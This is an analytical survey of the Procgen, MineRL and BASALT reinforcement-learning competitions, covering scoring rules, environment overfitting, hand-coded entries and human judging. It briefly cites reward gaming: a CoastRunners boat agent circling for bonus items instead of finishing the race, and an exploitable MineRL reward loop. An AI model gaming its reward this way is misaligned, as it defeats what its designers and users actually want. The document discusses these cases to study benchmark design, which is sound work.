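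Take an algorithm that has been fitted too closely to the public games, so that its agents average 0.80 on those and 0.40 on the secret ones. Its Round 2 score is

6 × 0.80/12 + 4 × 0.40/8 = 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60

A more even algorithm that gets 0.65 on every game scores 0.65 and beats it.

AIcrowd's rules promised the same balance for the final, with the four secret games counting as much as the 16 public ones. But *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), the organisers' paper on the contest, gives all 20 games equal weight, which reduces the secret games' share from a half to a fifth. Under that rule the overfitted algorithm gets

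(16 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.40) ÷ 20 = 0.72

and the even one still gets 0.65, so the order reverses. The final evaluation was more thorough than Round 2 in most ways, but it punished environment overfitting less.

### The results

The paper reports these scores for the organisers' baseline and the best entry in each track:

| Track | Training levels per game | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample efficiency | Unlimited | 0.370 | 0.768 |
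| Generalisation | 200 | 0.200 | 0.608 |

The best entry doubled the baseline's score in one track and tripled it in the other, but the gains in points were almost identical, at 0.398 and 0.408. With training restricted to 200 levels, the baseline scored 0.170 lower and the winning score was 0.160 lower. The entrants may mostly have found ways to learn faster, raising both scores while leaving the drop from having few levels about the same. As a share of the score, however, the drop shrank from 46% to 21%. The totals alone don't show which comparison is the better guide.

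The organisers knew that the tracks overlapped. Dipam Chakraborty, an entrant, asked on the forum how anyone could separate sample efficiency from generalisation if agents had not mastered their training levels after eight million steps. An organiser agreed that the scoring somewhat favoured sample efficiency and called the link between the two "unfortunate". With unlimited computing, the organisers would have trained every agent in the generalisation track until it stopped improving. Because computing was limited, an agent that learned slowly would score badly even if it would eventually have generalised very well.

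Still, one entrant came second in one track and eighth in the other, a difference that a single combined ranking would have hidden.

The published results also conflict over who won. In December 2020, Amazon named Chakraborty and Nhat Quang Tran (team Gamma) as winners of the generalisation track, and Adrien Gaidon and Blake Wulfe (team TRI) as winners for sample efficiency. The table in the organisers' paper, which appeared the following March, has TRI ahead for generalisation and Gamma in fifth place. That December, an entrant had asked on the forum why the generalisation scores were so similar to the sample-efficiency scores, and even higher for some teams, when generalisation ought to be harder. The scores in the paper don't show that pattern. Perhaps the organisers corrected the numbers in between. If so, they did not fully update the paper's description of the methods, which credits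 the top two teams with the algorithm that Gamma and TRI had both used.

### How much of it was tuning?

That algorithm was phasic policy gradient, or PPG. A PPG agent learns a policy, which chooses its actions, and a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Both depend on the same information from the screen, such as where the enemies are, so it helps if they share part of a network. But training the shared part for one purpose can disturb what it has learned for the other. PPG alternates between two phases to reduce this interference while still sharing features. In the policy phase, it improves the agent's choice of actions. In the auxiliary phase, it trains the policy's network to predict rewards as well, while keeping its choices of action close to what they were.

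Gaidon and Wulfe added data augmentation, which means altering the training images at random so that the network doesn't depend on incidental details. They used it only in the auxiliary phase, where it could affect the features the network learns without directly disturbing how it chooses actions. They also experimented with rescaling the rewards. Chakraborty and Tran also modified PPG in several ways. The winners also used regularisation, which covers techniques that make a network less likely to fit its training data too closely.

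Both teams also tuned their settings, so it is hard to say how much PPG itself contributed. The gap of about 0.4 between the baseline and the best entries reflects a new algorithm, several additions to it and much trial and error. A fair comparison would require tuning the baseline just as hard. This is a serious concern because the runner-up in the Sonic contest got most of the way to first place with an adjusted baseline. However, both teams that Amazon named as winners had settled on PPG, which suggests that the choice of algorithm mattered.

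Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, several of whom helped organise the contest, had introduced PPG that September and tested it on the 16 public Procgen games. Its success on the same games a few weeks later is therefore weak evidence that it would work on others. In the contest, only the four secret games could provide better evidence.

The paper does not compare overall scores on the public and secret games, which would have been the most useful comparison. It shows results for individual games only as charts, and the charts for the generalisation track show performance on the training levels instead of the new ones. A large drop on the secret games would have suggested environment overfitting, though it would need to be checked against the baseline in case the secret games were harder to learn.

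### The best of three runs

Under the rules, the organisers would train each finalist's agents three times and average the results. In reply to an entrant's question in *How were generalization scores calculated?*, they said they had instead reported the best of the three results.

Taking the best of three runs inflates scores. If an algorithm's results are normally distributed, its best of three will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above its true mean. This increase is larger for algorithms whose results vary more, so it can change the ranking. Suppose one algorithm averages 0.700 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and another averages 0.695 with a standard deviation of 0.020. Their expected best-of-three scores are about 0.704 and 0.712, so the worse and less reliable algorithm would usually rank higher.

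An average over 20 games is fairly stable because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out, so picking the best run can hardly explain a lead of 0.4 over the baseline. But it could easily have changed the order of entries with similar scores. Many contests have this problem.

### Were the secret games secret enough?

Entrants could not download the four secret games, but they got feedback on them. These games made up half of the Round 2 leaderboard score, and the same four were used again in the final. A team could change a setting, submit the code and see whether its score went up. With enough submissions, it could tune an algorithm to games it had never seen. The ten games the organisers added for the final were public, so teams could already practise on them.

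The earlier contests were stricter about this. The 2008 organisers used one set of hidden environments for the leaderboard and another for the test, and OpenAI replaced all five of its leaderboard levels before the Sonic final. Doing the same with games takes more work, because somebody has to design and program each one. Still, the Procgen organisers could have kept two of the four games off the leaderboard until the end.

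The organisers made the secret games for the contest in the same style as the public ones, as small, quick games with generated levels. The developers' paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, describes coping with new visual appearances as a main source of difficulty in every Procgen game. Augmenting the images is a natural remedy for this, and it would probably help in further games of the same type. A good result on the secret games would therefore show that a method had not been fitted to 16 particular games. The method might still be fitted to Procgen as a whole, and do much worse in an environment where the hard part is planning far ahead or remembering something that has left the screen.

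## Mining a diamond in Minecraft: the MineRL competitions of 2019 to 2021

The Procgen organisers guarded against programs tailored to particular games by adding games that entrants had not seen. MineRL used only Minecraft, which millions of people already knew how to play. Its organisers tried to stop entrants from building that knowledge into their programs, and by 2020 they were even disguising the game's controls.

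In Minecraft, players gather materials from a world of blocks and turn them into tools. The MineRL competition ran at NeurIPS in 2019, 2020 and 2021 with the same main task, ObtainDiamond.

### The task and the recordings of human play

The agent starts at a random place in a newly generated world, with an empty inventory. It has 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes of game time, to get a diamond. Twenty times a second, it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the view ahead and a count of the items it holds. It can then move, turn the camera, hit things, and place, craft or smelt items.

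To mine a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe, which it can make only after working through a series of simpler items. It gets a reward the first time it obtains each one in an episode:

| Item | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 67 |
| Furnace | 32 | 99 |
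| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A team's score is its average total over 100 or 200 episodes. An agent that makes a furnace in every episode but never finds iron scores 99. An agent that finds one diamond in 100 episodes and gets nothing in the rest scores 15.7, which would have been enough for sixth place in 2019.

In the proposal for the second contest, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2021) consider it practically impossible to find a diamond by exploring at random. The organisers therefore gave entrants over 800 hours of human play, made up of more than 60 million frames, each paired with the player's action. They had collected this data on a public Minecraft server by storing the messages between each player's computer and the server, which let them replay a session with different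 textures or lighting.

Most of these recordings show simpler tasks, such as chopping trees or walking to a marked location. Mao, Wang and colleagues, who entered in 2020, counted only 211 recordings of the diamond task (*SEIHAI*, 2021).

### 2019: new textures, familiar commands

In the first contest, teams submitted finished agents in Round 1, and the best 13 went on to Round 2, where the organisers retrained each entry from scratch for up to six days and up to eight million frames of practice. For this round, the organisers also used textures that no entrant had seen, so that wood and stone looked different, and altered the set of actions (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*).

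Entrants still built in some behaviour by hand. They could not write a policy that switched from chopping to crafting after a certain number of logs, but they could define actions by hand as long as the definition didn't depend on what the agent observed. All of the top nine teams reduced the set of actions, for example by removing those that human experts almost never used. Some also used small hand-shaped subpolicies, which are policies for one part of the task. New textures could do little to prevent this, because they change how a tree looks, but entrants can still tell what a crafting command does from its name. The organisers relabelled the actions for Round 2, but the new labels still had a recognisable meaning.

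A committee also took longer than expected to check the entries by hand. According to AIcrowd's *Announcement* of the Round 1 scores, older versions of the simulator contained an "easily exploitable reward loop", which had let several entries collect rewards that should have been impossible. The organisers said they would re-run the top entries that had used those versions.

No team found a diamond. The winners, CDS, scored 61.61, and the runners-up scored 42.41 with an agent trained entirely on recordings of human play.

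### The four defences of 2020

The organisers kept the same task but tightened the protocol. They describe four defences, each meant to prevent a different way of winning without a better learning method.

The first was retraining, as in 2019. The organisers also deleted large files from the submitted code so that nobody could include a previously trained network.

The second was domain randomisation, varying an environment so that a method can't depend on its details. For Round 2 the organisers changed the textures, the effects of actions and some of the game's dynamics. They made matching changes to the human recordings, so an algorithm could still learn the altered game from them.

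The third was a limit on resources. Each entry could train for up to four days on one P100, a graphics processor the organisers treated as the top end of consumer hardware. It could use up to eight million frames of practice, which is about 111 hours of play or 444 full-length episodes. A team with a large computing budget could still run more experiments beforehand, but it couldn't give its final agent more training than anyone else's.

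The fourth measure, and the only new one, was to disguise the observations and actions. Written rules covered what these measures missed. For example, entrants could reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, but not for approaching things that looked like trees.

### How the disguise worked

In the original environment, an entrant could write a line of code to make the agent craft a wooden pickaxe. The disguised environment represented every action as a list of 64 unlabeled numbers, and it represented the inventory the same way.

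An autoencoder did the translation. This is a pair of neural networks: an encoder g, which turns an original action into 64 numbers, and a decoder f, which turns 64 numbers back into an action. The agent picks a point z in the box Z = [−1, 1]⁶⁴, meaning that each of the 64 numbers lies between −1 and 1, and the game carries out f(z). Guss and colleagues trained the networks to minimise

L = E_y[ d(f(g(y)), y) + H(g(y), Z) ] + E_z[ H(f(z), X) ]

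X is the set of valid actions, y is an action sampled from X, z is a point sampled uniformly from the box, and E is the average over those samples. The function d measures how much two actions differ. H is a penalty that is zero when a point lies inside the given set and grows steadily as the point moves outside it.

The first term, d(f(g(y)), y), is the reconstruction error. If the encoder turns "craft a wooden pickaxe" into a list of numbers, the decoder must turn that list back into the same command. This keeps every original action available to the agent.

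The second term, H(g(y), Z), penalizes codes that fall outside the box. For this kind of box, the penalty is the sum of max(0, |zᵢ| − 1) over the 64 numbers, so a code with one number at 1.3 and the rest within range has a penalty of 0.3.

The third term, H(f(z), X), works in the opposite direction, taking random points in the box and penalising the decoder if it decodes any of them into something that isn't a valid action. Without this term, an agent that explored by trying random points might spend much of its time on meaningless commands.

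An entrant cannot tell what an action does from its position in the box. To write "craft a pickaxe" by hand, they would have to know which 64 numbers to use. They might work this out by comparing the recorded actions with what happens on screen, although the rules forbade getting round the disguise. But the organisers also changed the encoding for Round 2, so numbers copied into the code would then have produced a different action. Code that learned the actions from the recordings would still work, because the organisers retrained it on recordings in the new encoding. The disguise therefore depended on retraining. If teams had submitted finished agents, changing the encoding would have broken every entry.

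### What happened to the scores

Again, nobody found a diamond, and the scores were mostly lower:

| Average of the top nine scores | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 31.77 | 8.13 |
| Round 2 | 25.84 | 16.42 |

The fall in Round 1 is about what one would expect if hand-shaped actions had contributed much to the 2019 results. But the teams and the training limits had changed too, so the fall can't be attributed to the actions alone. The organisers also thought the pandemic had reduced the number of submissions, which fell from 662 to 513 even though twice as many teams took part.

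Only seven of the nine teams in the Round 2 average for 2020 scored above zero, and nearly half of the total came from one team, cit-ec.de, which scored 72.51. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports in a footnote that the organisers later disqualified the 2020 winner for breaking the rules, without specifying which rule. If its score is removed, the average drops to 8.36, about a third of the 2019 figure.

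Even if the score had stood, it would have been weak evidence of robustness. The team's score rose from 6.40 in Round 1 to 72.51 in an altered game, but the team had also switched from a track that allowed learning only from recordings to the main track, where agents could practise in the game as well.

HelloWorld, the team of Mao and colleagues, took over first place, and its score also rose, from 19.84 to 39.55. Its Round 1 entry had three subpolicies, for chopping trees, making a wooden pickaxe and digging stone. For Round 2 this team also changed its entry, adding a subpolicy for making stone tools and another for searching underground. The organisers would have had to train the same code on both versions of the game to find out how much the new textures and encoding lowered an entry's score.

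The reward scale also had a large effect on HelloWorld's score. In 72 of its 200 test episodes, the agent collected no logs, often because it started in the water, in a desert or on a cliff. In 47 it got as far as a furnace, and in another 14 it found iron ore. Those 61 episodes produced about 88% of its score.

### Teams learn the menu from human play

With the labels gone, entrants needed another way to limit the choice of actions, because most algorithms that learn by trial and error work poorly when they must choose among all possible lists of 64 numbers. The usual solution was K-means clustering, which sorts data points into a chosen number of groups, K, so that each point is close to the average of its group. Teams applied it to the actions in the human recordings, then let their agents choose only among the K averages. At least four of the top nine teams in Round 1 did this.

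As Guss and colleagues say, the technique emerged from the disguise, but entrants didn't have to invent it because all of the organisers' 2020 baselines already used K-means.

One team used 120 groups and another used 150. The second team found that with fewer groups, some rare but important actions were missing from the set of available actions. A player may chop at a tree for hundreds of frames but needs only one frame to craft a pickaxe, so an algorithm that looks for common actions can easily miss the crafting commands.

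HelloWorld got around this by using the inventory. The inventory numbers were disguised, but the team could still see when they changed. They put actions that changed the inventory in one set and all others in a second set, which they expected to be mostly movement. For chopping and digging, they made 30 groups from each set. For crafting, they kept only the actions that changed the inventory. The subpolicy for stone tools then picked at random from this short list until it had made a stone pickaxe and a furnace. It succeeded in about 85% of the episodes in which the agent had collected enough stone.

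This is clever, and it stays within the rules as Mao and colleagues read them. The disguise prevented the team from writing "craft a stone pickaxe". But they knew that crafting changes the inventory, that few actions do so, and that the order of the two items doesn't matter, so they could write something nearly equivalent.

### Were the entries specific to Minecraft?

Guss and colleagues concluded that the entries were "non-specific to the competition environment". Their evidence is that the best algorithms still worked in Round 2, after the organisers changed the textures, dynamics and encoding. This rules out the crudest tailoring, such as a fixed sequence of commands.

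The conclusion is still too strong, and most of the reasons are in the same report. The organisers changed the image's textures but did not otherwise disguise it, so it still showed a three-dimensional world of blocks from the player's point of view, and entrants could choose their networks with that in mind.

Entrants also used their own knowledge of the game. Three of the seven teams that scored in Round 2 divided the task into stages, with a separate policy for each. HelloWorld's subpolicies were called ChopTree, CraftWoodenPickaxe, DigStone, CraftStonePickaxe and RandomSearch, and the team chose a learning method to suit each one. A network trained on human recordings controlled when to switch between them, as the rules required, but people had chosen the subpolicies. Mao and colleagues write that they divided the task "based on human priors".

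One could defend dividing the task into stages as a general method, since many tasks outside Minecraft also consist of steps that must come in order. If those tasks are the target, the division is not overfitting. But that defence requires testing the method on another such task, which the organisers did not do. They describe the natural next step as putting a second domain through the same kind of autoencoder and retraining the entries there. This test would have been fairly easy to describe but probably hard to run, since each entry would need another set of recordings and another few days of training. The 2021 contest kept the existing rules and did not add a second domain.

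So the 2020 entries were probably less specific to Minecraft than the 2019 ones, but no one knows whether any of them would have worked in another game.

### 2021: the easier track finds diamonds

The strict rules had made the contest hard to enter. For 2021 the organisers kept those rules for a research track and added an introductory track, where teams could write behaviour by hand, use readable actions and train for as long as they liked. Teams in this track submitted only a finished agent, which the organisers tested in worlds it had not seen.

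Two teams did well in both tracks, which makes for an unusually direct comparison:

| Team | Introductory track | Research track |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 22.97 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 76.97 |

WinOrGoHome's entry in the introductory track found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, the first anyone had found in three years of the contest. The team had designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and written a more detailed reward. They then trained with PPO on 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the research track's limit. No one can tell how much of the gap came from the hand-designed parts and how much from the extra training.

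X3's introductory entry relied on handwritten rules for every stage except chopping trees, which it left to a learned policy, and it got a diamond in about 10% of runs. Kanervisto and colleagues explain why this division made sense. Once the agent has the materials, crafting takes a single if-then statement, but a learning agent encounters the right moment to craft an item only once per episode and has to discover which conditions matter. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program, but a learning agent gets plenty of practice at it.

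In the research track, X3 nearly doubled HelloWorld's winning score from the year before. *JueWu-MC* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry, which also worked in stages. The team derived the seven stages from the rewards in the recordings, merging items that players usually obtained in quick succession and keeping slow ones separate. This is more general than naming the stages by hand, but the team still chose a different method for each stage: imitation for the wooden pickaxe, random choice among three groups of actions for the furnace, and PPO with two additions for iron ore.

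One addition trained the agent to concentrate on the parts of the image that an action changes. The other rewarded it for reaching states like those in its own successful attempts. Neither idea seems to depend on Minecraft, but Lin and colleagues tested them only in that game and left others for future work.

The winning team's agent scored more than 100 in the team's own tests but 76.97 in the contest. The team blames the drop on an update to the MineRL software between its version and the one on the contest's servers, and reports that many teams had the same problem. If the team is right, an accidental change lowered its score by about a quarter, which suggests that these scores were fragile.

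Returning teams did build on earlier work, which had been one of the organisers' worries. WinOrGoHome's research entry was an improved version of an entry from 2020. Among other changes, it gave more weight in training to moments when the disguised inventory changed, much as HelloWorld had done when sorting actions. The third-placed team, SneakySquids, tried to bring in something from another domain by adapting GPT-2, a language model, to predict players' actions. The adapted model learned faster than the same kind of network without training on text, but its final score was only 14.35.

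### Diamonds outside the contest

The later results came from researchers who worked under different limits. In 2022 OpenAI published video pretraining, or VPT. OpenAI paid contractors to play Minecraft, recorded their keyboard and mouse inputs, and used the recordings to train a network that predicts which keys a player is pressing in a video. It then used the network's predictions as labels to train an agent to imitate tens of thousands of hours of YouTube gameplay, and improved the agent by reinforcement learning. The agent found diamonds, but its training used 720 graphics processors for nine days.

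*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, an algorithm that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data, using one processor for nine days. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. It then trains its policy on sequences generated by that model, so it learns more from each real step. Every agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps.

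DreamerV3's result isn't directly comparable with the contest's results. DreamerV3 had 12.5 times as much practice as the contest allowed, and its episodes lasted 30 minutes instead of 15. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, so the contest's time limit was short even for people. Hafner and colleagues also followed earlier work in changing how the game handles breaking blocks, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one. They measured whether an agent ever found a diamond in training, which is easier than finding one regularly.

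DreamerV3, however, is much better evidence on overfitting than any MineRL entry. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots and Procgen, where DreamerV3 matched PPG, the algorithm behind the leading entries in the 2020 contest. They then ran it on Minecraft without further tuning, partly because tuning there would have taken too long. They showed that their method was fairly general by running it in many domains, whereas the MineRL organisers had tried to get general methods by hiding the details of one. Their approach doesn't rule out some tuning to the other benchmarks, but nobody has to guess which pieces of human knowledge are harmless.

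Dreamer 4, a successor, addressed a problem similar to the one in MineRL's track for learning only from recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of the contractors' play without letting it practise in the real game. Its only input is the game image, and it acts through the mouse and keyboard. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 one-hour test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. VPT, without its reinforcement learning stage, rarely got beyond making sticks.

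Dreamer 4 used no practice by the contest's measure, but it had about three times as many frames of human play as MineRL provided, and it trained on at least 256 of Google's specialised processors. A fixed list of prompts also guided it through the intermediate tasks in order, which is the kind of knowledge the contest's rules were meant to exclude. Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on videos of a robot arm and found that it could predict what happens when the arm picks up or pushes objects. This is some evidence of transfer for the world model, but they did not train a policy to control a robot.

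### What the contest passed on

MineRL seems to have influenced later research mostly by giving it a well-defined goal and the software to pursue it. DreamerV3 ran on an adapted MineRL environment, and Hafner and colleagues cite the competitions as a reason to regard mining a diamond as an important challenge. Their review of earlier work on Minecraft discusses MineRL's environments and VPT, but none of the contest's winning entries. Neither version of Dreamer learned from the contest's 60 million frames.

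Researchers still use diamond mining as a test. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) includes a task called "Mine Diamond from Scratch", with ten milestones. In *EviCraft* (2026), a test of agents built on language models, a group of "Flash" models got the diamond in 32% to 40% of runs when they could use only what their character could perceive. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, got it in 72%. The Flash models' success rate rose to between 76% and 94% when they could also use information about the surrounding world that their character couldn't see.

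These agents face few of the restrictions that made the original contest hard. They don't have to learn the game within eight million frames, and a language model's training data very likely included instructions for making a pickaxe. The 2020 rules barred any model trained on Minecraft data. In three years, no research entry found a diamond under the contest's limits, and the later successes all changed at least one of those limits. These successes show that agents can now do the task, but not whether an algorithm can learn it from so little practice without a description of how Minecraft works.

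## Minecraft tasks judged by people: the BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 several MineRL organisers helped start a second Minecraft contest at NeurIPS, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks (BASALT). Its tasks had no reward function. A program can easily check whether an agent has mined a diamond, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether a waterfall is beautiful. The organisers instead described each task in words and paid people to watch videos of the agents and decide which had done better.

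### Why the organisers left out the reward

A coded reward defines the best behaviour in every possible situation, including those its author never thought of. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to go round in circles collecting bonus items. It scored very well but never finished the race. Shah and colleagues prefer to treat a reward as one piece of evidence about what the designer wants, along with demonstrations, corrections and people's comparisons of different attempts. They use the term "learning from human feedback" for training an agent on such evidence.

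Researchers had usually tested these methods on standard reinforcement learning tasks by checking whether an agent that couldn't see the reward still scored well. Shah and colleagues think many of those tasks reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies and has to start again, so even an agent that only looks for things it hasn't seen before tends to score well. Minecraft players may farm, build or explore, so an agent can learn little from the game itself about what its designer wants.

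### Four tasks described in words

This is roughly what the 2022 instructions asked for:

| Task | Instructions | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and stop inside it | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Next to a village house, build a pen with a gate and at least two animals of one kind, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
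| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's style and in a suitable place, without harming the village, then show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

Agents started with the materials they needed, such as a bucket of water or fences. Minecraft has no camera, so the "picture" was whatever the agent was looking at when it ended the episode. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, gave entrants and judges the same task descriptions.

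In 2021 entrants received 40 to 80 recordings of people doing each task. In 2022 they had nearly 14,000 videos and could start from VPT, an OpenAI model trained to play Minecraft from online videos.

### From two videos to a rating

The organisers recorded every agent in the same test worlds, which entrants had not seen. A judge then read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task in the same world, and picked the better one or called a draw. In 2022 judges also answered specific questions, such as which house better matched the village's style, and had to justify their choice in at least 100 characters.

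TrueSkill, a rating system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006, turned these choices into scores. It gives each agent a mean μ, which is the current estimate of its skill, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty of that estimate. When agent A beats agent B, the means change as follows:

μ_A rises by v × σ_A² ÷ c, and μ_B falls by v × σ_B² ÷ c

where c = √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)

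Here β is how much an agent's performance varies between matches, and v is larger when the result is more surprising. Suppose A, a new agent, beats B, which has already played many matches. Both have a mean of 25, but σ is 8 for A and 2 for B. If β is 4, then c = √(32 + 64 + 4) = 10. Because the means are equal, v is about 0.80, so A rises by 0.80 × 64 ÷ 10 = 5.1 points and B falls by 0.80 × 4 ÷ 10 = 0.3. The uncertainty about A also shrinks, from 8 to about 6.2. If A had started with a mean of 15, its win would have been more surprising, so v would have been about 1.53 and A would have gained 9.8 points.

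Under Elo, the older system from chess, B would lose as many points as A gained. TrueSkill changes a well-established rating less, and its uncertainty estimates help organisers choose the most informative matches.

The ratings for each task then had to be put on a common scale:

score = (x − m) ÷ max(s, 1)

where x is the agent's rating, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings for that task. The final score is the average over the four tasks. The minimum of 1 in the denominator matters when all the agents do about equally well. If s were 0.1, an agent only 0.2 above the mean would otherwise get a score of 2.0. With the minimum it gets 0.2.

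In 2021 one task dominated the result, although the organisers had wanted to prevent this. The winning team, KAIROS, scored 2.81 on the waterfall task and averaged slightly below zero on the other three. On those three alone, it would have come fourth.

### The best entries and the human players

The contest grew from 37 teams in 2021, only ten of which entered all four tasks, to 63 in 2022. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that they needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking. In 2022, 65 paid workers supplied 3,049 usable comparisons, after the organisers threw out 417 poor ones.

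Two of the organisers also recorded themselves doing the tasks in 2022, and judges compared their videos with the agents'. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these scores:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
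| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

Both human players beat every entry on every task by a wide margin. GoUp's lead over the other teams came mostly from the waterfall and house tasks.

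### How much the winners wrote by hand

KAIROS, the 2021 winner, combined learning with a large amount of handwritten code. In *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) explain that the team trained one network on the recordings to move the agent around, and another on 81,888 images labelled by people to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and other useful sights. The team wrote fixed sequences of actions for the harder parts of each task, and rules for when to switch between them. The code estimated the agent's position by adding up its steps, using a walking speed of about 0.216 metres per frame, and the estimate drifted whenever the agent got stuck against something.

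The next two teams relied much more on learning. Obsidian used the same imitation method for all four tasks, changing only a few settings and the available actions. NotYourRL planned to train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two clips a person would prefer. The team ran short of time, so it generated the preferences automatically instead of collecting them from people. For example, clips of humans always ranked above clips of the agent, and later clips ranked above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy but did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted a version trained only by imitation.

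None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback, although the rules allowed ten hours of it during training. Their human data came from recordings and labels.

In 2022 GoUp went further with handwritten code. It used VPT, fine-tuned on videos of people looking for caves, to walk around, and trained further networks to recognise what it was looking for:

| Task | What the networks learned to recognise | What people wrote by hand |
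|---|---|---|
| Cave | Caves and holes (10,000 images) | The sequence of stages |
| Waterfall | Mountain tops (1,750 images) | The actions for making the waterfall |
| Pen | Animals (4,000 images) and flat ground (10,000 images) | The sequence of stages and the building actions |
| House | Flat ground (the same images as for the pen) | Levelling the ground and building pillars, walls and doors |

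GoUp learned from human data how to find things, but its building was mostly scripted. It did best on the waterfall and the house, where a script could handle much of the task. It lost to UniTeam on finding a cave, which depends mainly on looking around. UniTeam's agent searched recordings of human play for the situation most similar to its own and copied what the person had done next.

KAIROS entered again in 2022 with a method much closer to what the organisers had hoped for, combining imitation with a reward model trained on people's choices between videos of the agent. The team came ninth with a score of −0.36, slightly below the baseline. Some of its rivals had improved too, so this is not a controlled comparison of the two approaches, but the result is unlikely to have encouraged other teams to give up their scripts.

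### There was no rule against hard-coding

BASALT let teams write behaviour by hand. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, the rules page for the second contest, permits "hardcoded rules to move the player around". Entrants could not read hidden information from the simulator, such as the distance to the nearest tree, and faced limits on computing and uploaded data. To detect cheating, the organisers retrained the leading entries, and in 2021 the retrained agents behaved much like the submitted ones.

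Shah and colleagues wanted the same freedom that a designer has outside a contest, and they expected handwritten solutions to do badly. In *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2021 discussion on the Alignment Forum, a critic could imagine solving the waterfall task without machine learning, given enough work. An organiser was a bit worried about this but predicted that "heuristics won't suffice either", unless a team put in more effort than it would need to build a system that learned from demonstrations.

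The critic was closer to the truth. GoUp used scripts and won against teams that had the same recordings and pretrained model, although scripts did not bring any team near human performance. GoUp put in a lot of effort, including labelling more than 25,000 images, but no team that relied on learning alone got a better result in the time available.

### What the judges could not see

Using human judges removed one way of overfitting, since entrants had no coded reward to exploit. Entrants could still tailor a method to the four tasks, which everyone knew in advance, and a judge watching a video of a good house could not tell whether the agent could have learned to build a bridge.

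On the forum, the same organiser defended announcing the tasks by arguing that designers of real systems also know what their systems are for. That is a good defence if the goal is to solve these four tasks, but according to the proposal, the organisers wanted general solutions and hoped that scoring all four tasks together would discourage code written for a single task. By that standard, GoUp's house-building script is environment overfitting. The organisers could have tested for such overfitting by retraining the leading entries on a fifth task, with new recordings and a description that entrants had never seen.

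The organizers tried to reward general methods with separate research prizes. In 2022, each adviser read descriptions of the entries, watched videos and chose one team for a $1,000 prize, compared with $7,000 for first place. KAIROS received one of the research prizes despite its low score.

Judges can also have preferences that the organisers don't share. Shah and colleagues accept this in their proposal, but argue that it hardly matters in a contest, because entrants should be trying to please the judges. This justifies awarding the prize on the judges' preferences, but it is a weaker defence of the benchmark, because an agent that exploits judges' habits has much the same fault as one that exploits a coded reward. There is no sign that any team did this, and the judges ranked human players highest and random actions lowest.

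Exploiting them would also have been difficult, because entrants got little feedback. Shah and colleagues had estimated that judging a single submission would cost about $100, so in 2021 they left the public leaderboard to volunteers and other entrants. The final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's. In 2022 an organiser graded one recording per task from 1 to 5. Unlike the Procgen entrants, who could tune their code to a leaderboard, BASALT entrants often couldn't tell whether even an honest change had helped.

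### Repeating the evaluation

A BASALT score measures an agent only relative to the others in its competition, so scores from different years can't be compared. Even within one year, the ranking may not be reliable. Only 0.12 points separated the top three in 2021, and Shah and colleagues think another round of judging could have ranked them differently. Judges called 80% of that year's matches draws. The share fell to between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task, but the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges.

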